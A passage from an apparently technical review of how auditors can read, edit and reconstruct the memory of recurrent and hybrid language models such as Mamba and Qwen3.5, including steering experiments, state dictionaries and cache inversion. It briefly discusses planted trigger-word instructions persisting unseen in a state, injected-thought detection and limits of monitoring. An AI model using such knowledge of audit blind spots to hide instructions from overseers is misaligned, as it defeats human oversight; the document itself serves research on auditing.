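The counts depend heavily on how much of the model the researchers examine. With lenses for only 23 of Mamba-2's 63 available blocks, the ranking method found 3.1 words and decomposition found 10.1. Neither method measures the model's total memory. Wang and Reid also didn't ask the models to recite the lists, so the counts don't show how many words a model could recall.

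Some of the words that Wang and Reid counted may also reflect a general idea such as "cities" rather than memories of particular entries. In Gurnee and colleagues' own list experiments, a few animal names were enough to bring nearly a whole family of 80 animals into the lens's top 25, including animals the model had not yet read. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at a time. Wang and Reid's saved ranking results contain only the number of words, so nobody can check from them how many came from earlier parts of the list.

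On the same ranking measure, Wang and Reid report 2.1 words for Pythia and 0.7 for Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger transformer that they had tested in the study of looped models. Both transformer figures come from the residual stream at the current comma, which doesn't need to hold the list, rather than from the key-value cache. Since the Mamba figure comes from its main memory, the comparison doesn't show that Mamba's memory is several times more readable than a transformer's.

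A fair test would also fit lenses to the cached keys and values and tune both readouts the same amount. Until someone runs that test, the list results support only the narrower conclusion that researchers can read some earlier words from a Mamba state without consulting the text.

### Making the model name another concept

To test whether the lens's word directions affect the output, Wang and Reid change internal values and observe the model's answers. In the simplest test, the prompt asks for a member of a category, such as a country. If the model would normally say "Canada", they replace the "Canada" direction with the "Brazil" direction and check whether "Brazil" enters the top five predictions. They use only replacement words that ranked below tenth before the edit.

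Exchanging the two amounts, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, worked in 114 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 when Wang and Reid edited both the residual stream and the state. They then tried a method they call sign-guarded steering:

x_new = x + |x · a| (b − a)

Here x is the vector to edit, a is the direction for the old concept and b is the direction for the new one. If x · a is 2, the edit subtracts two units of "Canada" and adds two units of "Brazil". The absolute value ensures that the edit always points towards the new concept. Without it, an x · a of −2 would push the model away from "Brazil".

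Guarded edits to both places moved the target into Mamba-2's top five in 333 of 335 trials, and editing the state alone did so in 258. Editing the state along random directions at the same strength never did, and reversing the guarded edit lowered the target's rank in every trial. These controls are good evidence that the word directions in the state can influence the model's output.

The guarded edits may succeed partly because they are stronger. They cover every prompt token and the middle half of the network, and their effects can accumulate as the state carries them forward. When Wang and Reid limited each state edit to a small fixed size, only 49 of 335 targets reached the top five, although the target's rank still improved in 332 trials. A near-perfect success rate under strong steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on these directions to the same extent.

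### Making the model use it

In a harder test, the model must use the new concept. In the language question described earlier, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer to Spanish. Answering "Mexico" counts as a failure, because the model has output the new concept without applying the relation in the question.

The table compares the two tests for guarded edits. The columns for naming give the trials in which the new concept entered the top five. The remaining columns give the number of correct two-hop answers out of 90:

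| Model | Naming, state edited | Naming, both edited | Two-hop, residual stream edited | Two-hop, state edited | Two-hop, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290/446 | 426/446 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 258/335 | 333/335 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 662/728 | 677/728 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 489/621 | 621/621 | 16 | 5 | 1 |

The two-hop state edits on Mamba-1 covered only 12 of the 33 blocks in the middle half of the network, so Mamba-1's low two-hop score may understate what editing the state can do. The Mamba-2 edits had no such gap, yet only two of 90 answers were correct, and one of those was already correct by the new standard before any edit.

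In many of the failures, the model outputs the substituted concept instead of the answer that depends on it. When Wang and Reid replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about Einstein's first name, the right answer became "Isaac". After guarded edits to both places, all four models in the table predicted "Newton". Mamba-2 produced the substituted concept in 37 of the 90 two-hop trials, and Mamba-3 did so in 74. The edit may push a word towards the output so strongly that it displaces the answer, but Wang and Reid say their records can't confirm that explanation.

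In Mamba-3, the best place to read a concept can differ from the best place to edit it. Reading the recurrent state and residual stream together usually recovers more than reading the residual stream alone, but editing both did worse than editing only the state. In one trial, replacing "elephant" with "snake" should have changed the output to "tongue". Editing the state did so, but editing both produced "snake". A failed joint edit therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that the concept is irrelevant, because another edit to the same model might work.

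Some of these failures also occur because the models are weak. Before any edit, Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly. Among those 25, the joint guarded edit produced the right new answer in four cases and the edited concept in ten. Pythia, the transformer of similar size, gave only two correct new answers in 90 with guarded edits and five with exchanges. The much better results on Claude models suggest that size or training may matter more than recurrence, but no experiment separates these effects.

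Wang and Reid also tried removing concepts. At each of Mamba-2's middle blocks, they found up to ten lens directions that best described the state and deleted them from it. The model kept all 37 of the answers it had originally got right. Removing lens directions from the residual stream left 22 correct, but removing comparable parts of it without regard to concepts left 22 or 26, so the drop was not clearly due to the loss of concepts.

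The 37 answers that stayed intact after the deletion are a strong reason not to treat a state reading as an explanation. The model may not need the readable directions to answer, or it may hold the same information in a form that the deletion misses. Guarded steering shows that changing the state along such directions can alter the output, but the deletion gives no evidence that Mamba-2 depends on them for these questions.

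### A hybrid with an unread cache

Nemotron 3.5 is the largest model in which Wang and Reid read the recurrent state. It has 52 blocks, 23 of which have a Mamba-2 state. Combining those states with the residual stream improved concept recovery in four of six families. But the Jacobian lens already worked poorly on this model's residual stream, where it did better than the simpler logit lens in only one family. The state lens found 3.1 list words, about half as many as in Mamba-2.

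Attention might explain that lower count, but Wang and Reid can't test this because they did not read the key-value cache. Nemotron also differs from the pure Mamba models in its size, training and other layers. A word missing from its state reading could be in the cache, in an untranslated part of the state, or nowhere in the model's memory.

Edits to Nemotron's state strongly affected naming but only weakly affected reasoning. Guarded edits to the state alone put the target in the top five in 489 of 621 trials but produced only five correct two-hop answers. Wang and Reid got better two-hop results with an unguarded edit to the residual stream alone, which produced 31 correct answers out of 90. Adding the unguarded state edit gave no improvement, and the state edit alone produced no correct answers.

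In a separate test, Wang and Reid inserted a concept such as "lightning" into the state and asked the model what thought it detected. Nemotron's top prediction was the inserted word in 93 of 99 trials, compared with 49 of 101 for Mamba-3, 4 of 99 for Mamba-2 and 0 of 99 for Mamba-1. The researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, including the statement that the model detected an injected thought. The result shows that some models can, when prompted, name a concept added to their state, but not that they would detect tampering or report their ordinary internal state accurately.

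## Taking apart what Qwen3.5 writes into its recurrent state

Wang and Reid's lens can show that a state contains "Seattle", but it can't show which token put it there. To find out, an auditor would have to break the state down into the writes that built it. Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid language models from Alibaba, is well suited to this because each token's write to the recurrent state has a simple, known shape.

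### One matrix for all the tokens

Qwen3.5's recurrent layers are a refined form of linear attention. As in ordinary attention, each token has a key, a value and a query, but the layer doesn't store the keys and values separately. It multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key, producing a matrix called their outer product, and adds that matrix to the state. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, write the update and the readout as:

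S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

The readout contains every stored value, weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. If the keys are perpendicular and the query equals one of them, the layer gets back exactly the value stored under that key.

Most keys are not perpendicular to each other. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 0), and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 5). The state is then the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (3, 4). Reading it with the first key gives (2, 3), which is the first value plus 0.6 of the second. This unwanted addition, called crosstalk, occurs because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6.

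As with Mamba's one-number state, different inputs can produce the same state. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the values (2, 3) and (0, 4) would also produce this matrix.

Crosstalk becomes unavoidable as the text gets longer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that the rank of the state (the number of independent outer products needed to build it) can't exceed the number of tokens or the number of entries in a key. In a head whose keys have 128 entries, the 129th token has no unused direction left, so the layer has to overwrite something or ignore part of the new information.

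If 1,000 earlier tokens had random keys with 128 entries and equally strong, unrelated values, their combined crosstalk would be about 2.8 times as strong as the value the layer was retrieving, based on the earlier estimate of √(k/d) for interference between random directions. A compressed state is therefore a superposition of tokens, in addition to any superposition of features within each token's key and value.

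### How the gated delta rule makes room

Plain linear attention can only add to its state. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, a layer introduced in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which can also erase. Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, write its update as:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t-1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The layer computes α_t and β_t, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. *STEPQuant* (2026) explains the rule as a sequence of steps:

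1. Shrink the old state by the factor α_t.
2. Use the new key to retrieve whatever the shrunken state holds under it.
3. Subtract the retrieved value from the new value.
4. Write the difference under the new key, with strength β_t.

In the two-token example, with α and β both equal to 1, the second key initially retrieves (1.2, 0), which is crosstalk from the first token. The layer subtracts this from (0, 5) and writes (−1.2, 5). Reading with the second key then gives exactly (0, 5).

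Reading with the first key, however, gives (1.28, 3), which is 0.64 of the first value plus 0.6 of the second. The rule has removed the crosstalk from the newest entry, but it has weakened the oldest entry and left its crosstalk unchanged. Decay weakens the oldest entry further. If α is 0.99 at every token, only 37% of an entry remains after 100 tokens, even if no later key overlaps with its key.

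The rule complicates auditing because what a token adds to the state depends on what the state already contains, so the same key and value can change the state differently in two conversations. The rule is also still changing, so tools designed around the current version may soon need redesigning. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls the strengths of erasing and writing separately, and its recurrent model averages 53.1% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 52.1% for Gated DeltaNet with a state of the same size.

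### A dictionary of writes

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a preprint from May, looks for recurring patterns in these writes. Young trained sparse autoencoders on the recurrent states of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest of the Qwen3.5 models he tested, as it read 5,000 passages of web text. He made each item in the autoencoders' dictionaries the outer product of two 128-entry vectors, the same form as a single write. An ordinary autoencoder would treat a 128-by-128 state as a list of 16,384 numbers, and each item in its dictionary would be equally long.

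Each dictionary has 2,048 items, up to 32 of which are active at a time. In the head that Young studied most closely, only 316 of the items were ever active on new text. Some of those seem to have recognisable roles. One responds to punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another to fragments of names that the text has just introduced.

Young then tested whether the items could replace real writes. At a position where an item was active, he removed the value-key product that the model had just written, inserted the item at its learned strength, and let the model continue. He did not change the erasing part of the update. For comparison, he deleted the write without replacing it and, separately, inserted a random item at the same strength.

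He scored each change by its KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they move away from the original. The table gives the medians for one head in each of three layers:

| Layer | Positions | Learned item | Write deleted | Random item | Learned item beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
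| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned item did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The rate was between 83% and 93% in each of the 15 heads of layer 9 that had active items, so the result doesn't depend on a single head. Young also adapted the method to Mamba-2-370M, which has a different kind of write, and the learned item did better than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

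For a typical item in layer 9, the replacement still changed the model's top prediction at about 40% of positions, compared with 63–70% for deletion. An item can therefore do better than deletion without describing the write faithfully.

The size of these effects is also puzzling. In another test, on 20 new passages, Young deleted every write at which a well-aligned item was active. The model's prediction error rose by only 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226. If deleting one write usually changes the top prediction, deleting many should raise the error by more than 0.005 bits.

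The special shape of the items may not be essential either. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the same Qwen state and reduced its output to the best-fitting single outer product. This simpler method beat deletion at 91.4% of positions in layer 9, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better, with 82.9% against 76.3% in an earlier, smaller version of the test.

### Predicting what an item does

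Young also derived a formula for how an item changes a token's logit, the score that a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. If someone adds an item v wᵀ to the state, the logit of a given token changes later in the text by approximately:

Δlogit ≈ G × (w · q_t) × (v · u)

G is the product of all the decay factors α since the edit, q_t is the current query, and u is the token's row in the model's output matrix. The formula comes from comparing runs with and without the added item. The later writes appear in both runs and cancel, leaving only the item, which each new token shrinks and partly erases. If w is nearly perpendicular to the later keys, the erasing has little effect and only the decay remains.

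For example, ten tokens with α = 0.9 reduce the item to about 35% of its original strength. If w · q_t is 0.5 and v · u is 2, the item then raises the logit by about 0.35. An auditor could use this calculation to predict which words an item will make more likely, and when.

The predictions fitted the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Young writes in the main text that he used no fitted parameters, but in the appendix he writes that he estimated G from the measurements, with a separate number for each combination of prompt, item and token. G has to account for everything the later layers do to the head's output, which the formula otherwise leaves out. With so many adjustable numbers, a close fit is much less impressive. The fit also held only for the model's top candidate tokens, and R² fell to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

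A better test is to choose the edit first and then measure its effect. Young used the formula to pick a direction that should make a particular token more likely, and wrote it into the state at a single position. The token's logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the formula predicted the size of the change poorly. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.16, and R² was −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average every time.

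Stronger edits had more visible effects. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, with three times the strength of a normal write. Tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 of the 20-token continuations, compared with a third without the edit. Tokens from the other three groups he tried, which were out of place in the text, never appeared.

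His erasure test had a much smaller effect. When he removed one item's contribution at 150 positions where it was active, the token it most promoted became about 11% less likely. That token's median rank was about 68,000, so the model was already unlikely to produce it.

Anyone repeating this work should check the code as well as the equations. Young's equation for the write puts the key first, but his readout multiplies the state by the query as if the key came second. The key and value vectors both have 128 entries, so swapping their order would not cause an error message.

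### Repeating a finding on a larger model

Other people must be able to confirm an auditor's report, ideally on the model that a company sells. Young reports several failures, which matter at least as much to an auditor as the successes. In the table below, alignment is the median cosine similarity between the items that Young classed as aligned and their closest real writes.

| Model | Alignment with real writes | Learned item beats deletion |
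|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.262 | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.085 | no rate given |
| Mamba-2-370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |

Young used the same training recipe on Qwen3.5-4B and tested 600 positions. The learned items did no better than chance against deletion, even though the autoencoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of its error on the smaller model. The two errors aren't strictly comparable, because the models' states may differ in scale, but Young takes the lower error as evidence that undertraining didn't cause the failure. His explanation is that training rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the whole state, which it can do well without learning items that match the individual writes.

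An auditor therefore can't use low reconstruction error as evidence that a dictionary's items are the model's real units of memory, or assume that a larger model will pass a test because a smaller one in the same family did. They would have to repeat the replacement test on the exact model under audit. If the result were at chance, they could still describe patterns in the state but not claim that the model writes them. Young claims in his appendix that the success rate is above 89% across the whole range of Qwen sizes, but his 4B result contradicts that.

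The fall in alignment from 0.262 to 0.152 to 0.085 supports the same conclusion. An item with a cosine of 0.262 to a write can account for at most 7% of the write's squared length, and one with a cosine of 0.085 for less than 1%. The alignment in the 27B model is still far above chance, so its items reflect something real about its writes. But an auditor who described one of those writes as a single item would typically leave out more than 99% of its squared length. The trend may be less regular than it looks, because Young measured only one head per model, each in a different layer.

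Alignment is a poor guide to success. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, well-aligned items beat deletion 91.4% of the time and the others did so 89.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. DeltaNet, which erases but does not decay, had almost perfect alignment and still failed the replacement test. An auditor therefore needs to run the intervention rather than rely on a similarity score.

When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random starting points, he got similar numbers of aligned and unaligned items, but fewer than 1% of the individual items came back. A second auditor who trained a new dictionary would probably not find "item 1335, which responds to list punctuation", even on the same model and text. Publishing the dictionary file, as Young has done, lets others repeat the calculation, but it doesn't show that the item is a fact about the model rather than about one training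 run. It would be safer to train several dictionaries and report only behaviour that all of them reveal, such as a dependence on list punctuation.

The logit formula also failed outside the smallest Qwen model, with an R² of −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 on Qwen3.5-4B. In 3,600 trials on Mamba-2, edits based on the formula did not make the chosen tokens appear more often. Young concludes that each architecture needs its own version of G. An auditor comparing two companies' hybrids would need to derive and validate a formula for each. The failure on Qwen3.5-4B shows that a formula may not carry over even between models that share an update rule.

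Steering worked once on the 4B model. When Young strengthened items that were more active at the ends of sentences, the average number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. He chose the best of several strengths after seeing the results, but the effect survived a correction for that. Strengthening random items raised the average to 19.0. Strengthening items for proper nouns in another layer did not change the share of capitalised words. These results suggest that an auditor can sometimes find a useful control in a larger model, but may not find one for a behaviour chosen in advance.

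No one appears to have independently replicated WriteSAE yet. The evidence that a Qwen state can be taken apart into meaningful writes comes from one researcher and mostly from one small model.

### Does unused capacity make a state easier to read?

If a state used only a few of its available directions, an auditor might be able to ignore the rest. Several teams have found that recurrent states are indeed far from full. Nazari and Rusch, the second of whom lists Liquid AI among his affiliations, measure this with the effective rank:

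effective rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + ... ) / σ_1²

The singular values σ_1, σ_2, ... give the strength of the state along each of its independent directions, from strongest to weakest. If all 128 are equal, the effective rank is 128. If the first three are 10, 1 and 1 and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 1.02. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, Nazari and Rusch found that the effective rank averaged 5.3% of its maximum, or about 7 out of 128. Individual heads ranged from 1% to 16%.

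The weaker directions may also matter to an auditor. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key dimensions from a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and briefly retrained it. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was no worse than before, but its accuracy at finding a single fact in a 4,000-token text fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. Much of the capacity that looked unused was evidently helping the model remember specific details, which an auditor reconstructing a run would want to recover.

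Wan and colleagues found the same weakness when they compressed the state of a similar model to a quarter of its size without retraining. Their method keeps the combinations of key dimensions that the model uses most, and with it, accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test fell from 70.5% to 60.4%. When they used Nazari and Rusch's method, which discards whole key dimensions, accuracy fell to 33.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They point out that a low rank doesn't mean the information sits in a few of the original dimensions. An auditor therefore can't just read the most active rows or columns of the state.

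Whether a state is "low rank" also depends on the definition. Sun and colleagues count every direction that is at least one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest. A state with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01 would have an effective rank of 128 by their definition and about 1 by Nazari and Rusch's. An auditor reporting how "full" a memory is would have to say which measure they used.

Sun and colleagues applied their more inclusive measure to Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model that also has linear attention layers. Its heads fell into two groups of about equal size, one whose rank stayed near zero and one whose rank rose to the maximum. Each head stayed in the same group throughout a text and across prose, computer code and mathematics. Surprisingly, the low-rank heads were essential for reasoning, while many high-rank heads were redundant. Removing redundant heads reduced the model's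 memory use by 38.9% and largely preserved its accuracy.

This is the best argument that low rank could help an auditor. If a few heads matter most, and they are the same heads in every conversation, the auditor knows where to start. Rank may also be useful for monitoring. When Sun and colleagues fed the model endlessly repeating text, as an attacker might, the ranks fell and rose in time with the repetition instead of following their usual pattern. A simple automatic check could look for that without anyone interpreting the contents of the state.

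Knowing where to look in the state doesn't make its contents readable. A strong direction in the state usually blends many tokens, because the calculation that finds these directions makes them perpendicular, while the model's keys are not. In an extreme case, the DeltaNet head that Young tested, a single direction accounted for 98% of the state's squared size, yet his replacement test failed. He explains that without decay, this direction is an average over all the writes so far, so an item that matches it carries little information about the latest token.

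Low rank can even make reading less reliable. Nazari and Rusch show that a small error in a query can, in the worst case, produce a relative error in the result that is larger by a factor of at least 1/√u, where u is the share of the capacity in use. At the average u of 5.3%, that factor is 4.3. The worst case arises when the memory being read is weak and the query error lies along a strong direction. An auditor using an approximate query to search for a weakly stored old instruction could easily retrieve something unrelated that is stored more strongly. Wang and Reid similarly found that the most influential directions were a poor guide to concepts.

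### Public dictionaries for Qwen3.5

Auditors can already choose from several sparse autoencoders for Qwen3.5, but almost none describe the recurrent state. The largest collection is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers seven models, including Qwen3.5 versions with 2, 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. It has a separate dictionary of about 32,000 to 128,000 items for the residual stream at each layer. The website Neuronpedia (2026) lets anyone browse the items for the 27-billion-parameter version.

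These dictionaries can help explain an output. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, an older Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the active items, found one associated with Chinese, and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. Other researchers have released similar dictionaries. *REINS-SAE* provides them for the residual streams of the 2B and 4B versions, and *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* covers the output of one layer's feedforward network, which processes each token separately.

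A residual-stream dictionary can detect information from the recurrent state only after a layer's query has retrieved it. If a user told the model early in a conversation to change its behaviour when a certain word appeared, the instruction might stay in the state for thousands of tokens without leaving a clear trace in the residual stream. Young's published dictionaries for the 0.8B, 4B and 27B models describe the state itself, but his replacement test supports only the one for the 0.8B model.

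## What a state snapshot and a key-value cache each preserve

An auditor often examines a conversation after it has ended and has only what the operator kept. That might be a snapshot of the state for a recurrent model, or the key-value cache for a transformer. The snapshot stays the same size however long the conversation was, but a smaller record helps only if it contains what the auditor needs.

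### How large the two memories are

Mamba-2 2.7B and Pythia-2.8B are convenient to compare because they have similar parameter counts and, according to Wang and Reid, the same residual stream width of 2,560 numbers. For every token, each of Pythia's 32 layers stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each, so its cache grows by 32 × 2 × 2,560 = 163,840 numbers per token.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mamba layer's state as a matrix with one row per channel and one column per state entry. With Mamba-2's default settings, each layer has 5,120 channels, twice the width of the residual stream, and 128 entries per channel. Across Mamba-2's 64 layers, the state has 64 × 5,120 × 128 = 41,943,040 numbers, exactly as many as Pythia's cache has for 256 tokens.

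For a short question, the snapshot is larger than the cache. At 2,048 tokens, the longest text Pythia can handle, the cache is eight times larger. Many newer transformers have smaller caches because several attention heads share one set of keys and values. If four heads shared each set, Pythia's cache would stay smaller than the Mamba-2 state until 1,024 tokens.

The state snapshot and the key-value cache are both far larger than the text they come from. At 16 bits per number, the snapshot takes up 84 megabytes, while 256 tokens of text take up about 500 bytes.

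### What a snapshot is good for

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) defines models with a fixed-size memory as those that carry only their state from one token to the next. If two conversations leave such a model in exactly the same state, it will respond to the same next message in the same way, apart from any randomness in how it picks words.

A complete snapshot therefore contains everything about the past that can still affect the model. An auditor could load it into many copies of the model, send each copy a different message and compare the replies. If an earlier user had told the model to change its behaviour at a certain word, the auditor could discover this even if the operator had deleted the conversation, but only by guessing the word.

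A transformer's cache allows the same experiments, because the cache and the next token also determine what the transformer does next. In *Shadow in the Cache*, a study of privacy risks, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) loaded caches from real conversations and asked the models to repeat the previous content. The replies averaged 0.58 for similarity of meaning and 0.42 for overlap in wording, where 1 is a perfect match. The models could convey much of the cached content but usually not the exact words.

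### How different pasts can lead to the same state

A record can determine a model's future without revealing its past. Suppose a model's state has only 8 bits, so it can take 256 values, and the model has to read three random letters and repeat them. There are 17,576 possible strings of three letters. Each state leads to only one reply, so the model can get at most 256 of them right and must fail on at least 98.5%. Jelassi and colleagues prove the general version:

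error rate ≥ 1 − |S| / D^L

Here |S| is the number of possible states, D is the number of different tokens and L is the length of the string. An auditor faces the same limit, because if two strings produce the same state, nobody can tell from that state which string produced it.

For Mamba-2, however, this limit is far beyond the length of any ordinary conversation. At 16 bits per number, its state has 671 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 15.6 bits, so the state could in principle hold about 43 million tokens. Lack of space would therefore not explain the model losing a phone number after two pages.

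The update rule better explains the loss of old information. If a layer shrinks its old state by 1% at every token, a write from 5,000 tokens ago has about 10⁻²² of its original strength. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so when the old write is added to newer ones of ordinary size, it is lost to rounding. Two conversations that differed only in that write would then end in the same state. A layer can preserve a write by shrinking its state more slowly, but the update rule determines what is kept before the model receives any question about it.

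A recurrent state can preserve every input if it can grow. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network whose final state allows exact recovery of all its inputs. The network puts each new input in its own slice of the state and shifts the older slices along, so anyone with the parameters can undo the calculation slice by slice. But the state needs one slice per input, so it grows with the text, as a key-value cache does.

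### Copying text and looking things up

Jelassi and colleagues tested how much models lose in practice by training transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba needed. In another test, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters and then gave them longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while a transformer with a specially designed position encoding was still nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

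Two lookup tests bear more directly on auditing. In both, the model had to find a short sequence within a longer string and output what came after it. When the researchers gave the sequence after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those it had trained on. When they gave the sequence first, it handled the longer strings perfectly, because it could search for the sequence as it read and ignore the rest. An audit usually resembles the harder test, since the auditor's question comes after the conversation.

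Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Pythia models with the first version of Mamba, at sizes from about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the same dataset. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text, but the smallest Pythia copied passages from the web far more accurately than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words made copying harder for both families, especially Mamba, and the largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly.

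The shuffling result suggests that an auditor is most likely to lose names, numbers and passwords. A model can rebuild much of ordinary prose from a rough summary because prose is predictable, but these details are not predictable. In a test with an invented phone book, the smallest Pythia found the right number more often than the largest Mamba once the book had 70 or more entries. The gap was smaller on a standard test of answering questions about a paragraph. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

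Newer models may do better, because Mamba-2 has eight times as many state entries per channel as the first version of Mamba, which has 16 by default. But even the first version's state has over five million numbers, far more than a 300-token passage requires. A separate probe might also extract more than the model itself can retrieve, as in the memory-erasing experiments by Afendulev and colleagues.

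### How many facts a state can hold

Koren and colleagues worked out how a small Mamba model retrieves facts, then used the mechanism to predict when the model would fail. They trained one-layer models on associative recall, the key-value task that Arora and colleagues also used. The short convolution combines each key with the value after it, and the layer compresses both before writing them to the state as an outer product. The other stored pairs then interfere with each lookup.

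They compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores each item at an address computed from its key. In Mamba the addresses overlap, so the table becomes less reliable as it fills up. The predicted probability of a correct answer is roughly:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V))

N is the number of state entries per channel, D is the model width, F is the number of pairs, and V is the vocabulary size. The constant a is 1 when the model answers a single query, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

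For a model with N = 32, D = 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula predicts correct answers 99.8% of the time with 16 pairs, 81% with 64 and 15% with 256. Recall therefore declines gradually, so an auditor can't assume that a model that remembers some facts remembers all of them.

Koren and colleagues trained models with many combinations of *N* and *D* and kept the best of several training runs for each. The models' accuracy closely followed the predicted curve, although the researchers had to adjust *a* for full Mamba models, which include nonlinear parts that the theory leaves out. They also prove that for any model with a fixed-size state to recall *F* facts reliably, the number of bits in its state must grow at least in proportion to *F* log *V*.

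Larger language models showed the same general trend. Koren and colleagues gave Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters lists that paired random eight-letter keys with five-digit numbers, then asked for one of the numbers. At every model size, accuracy fell as the list got longer. The largest model recalled the most, but among the smaller ones, accuracy did not consistently improve with size. The researchers caution that they have not yet shown that their formulas for artificial tasks also apply to ordinary language.

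One of their results is encouraging for an auditor who has only a snapshot. The raw state of their simplified model looked random, but multiplying it by matrices built from the model's parameters produced a table in which the stored pairs stood out. The table is more precise than the words Wang and Reid recovered with a lens, because it shows which value belongs to which key, but it doesn't show when the model read each pair. The method also requires a model with a single layer and no gates or other nonlinear steps, so it would not work unchanged on a 64-layer language model.

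### How readable a cache is

A key-value cache keeps a separate entry for every token, so an auditor studying the 5,000th token knows which entry to examine. But each entry is a set of vectors rather than a word, and the information in those vectors differs by layer. In the first layer, a key and a value depend only on the token and, in many models, its position. By the second layer, attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens. In a deep layer, the entry for the word "it" may contain more information about the preceding sentence than about "it".

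Luo and colleagues tried to calculate the input directly from the stored keys and values. They recovered the text almost perfectly from the first layer of some models, but scored below 10% on deeper layers. In several newer models, the calculation failed even on the first layer, because keys and values have fewer dimensions than the vectors they are computed from.

A second method did much better. Luo and colleagues ran a copy of the model on possible next tokens and looked for the one that reproduced the stored entry. After calibrating the method on known text, they recovered nearly everything from any layer they tried. The results were worse and depended on the layer when they used the parameters of a closely related model, and the method failed completely with those of a different model. An auditor therefore needs the model itself as well as its cache.

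Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, explain why such a search can succeed. They prove that a transformer trained in the ordinary way almost certainly gives every prompt a different final residual-stream vector at the last token. They also tested 100,000 prompts, making about 5 billion comparisons per model, and found no two with the same vector.

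They also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the residual-stream vectors at a single layer. It starts with the first token and tries candidates until one produces the stored vector, then adds that token to the prompt and moves on to the next. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each.

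The search is fast because it can identify one token at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt requires at most about a million attempts. With only the last token's vector, the auditor would have to test whole prompts, of which there are about 10⁹⁴. Nikolaou and colleagues say recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, similarly distinguishes knowing that there is one correct answer from being able to compute it.

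The theorem is compatible with the counting argument because it treats the numbers in the last vector as exact, while computers round them. Once rounded, a vector of fixed size can distinguish only a limited number of texts. The last vector of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can distinguish all possible texts only up to about 3,900 tokens, although the model accepts about 128,000. Some long texts must therefore produce the same vector, even if nobody ever finds two that do.

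A fixed-size memory can apparently identify a short text uniquely. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this only for transformers, but the counting argument doesn't rule it out for a state as large as Mamba-2's. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes models that are invertible in the strict mathematical sense from those that someone can find a way to invert in practice. Auditors need the second kind, and the cache has the advantage of a known inversion method.

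Even a complete key-value cache omits the queries, which the model discards after use. Attention weights depend on both queries and keys, so an auditor can see that an instruction was available to the model at the 5,000th token but has to recompute the query to find out whether the model attended to it.

### Rerunning the model from its text

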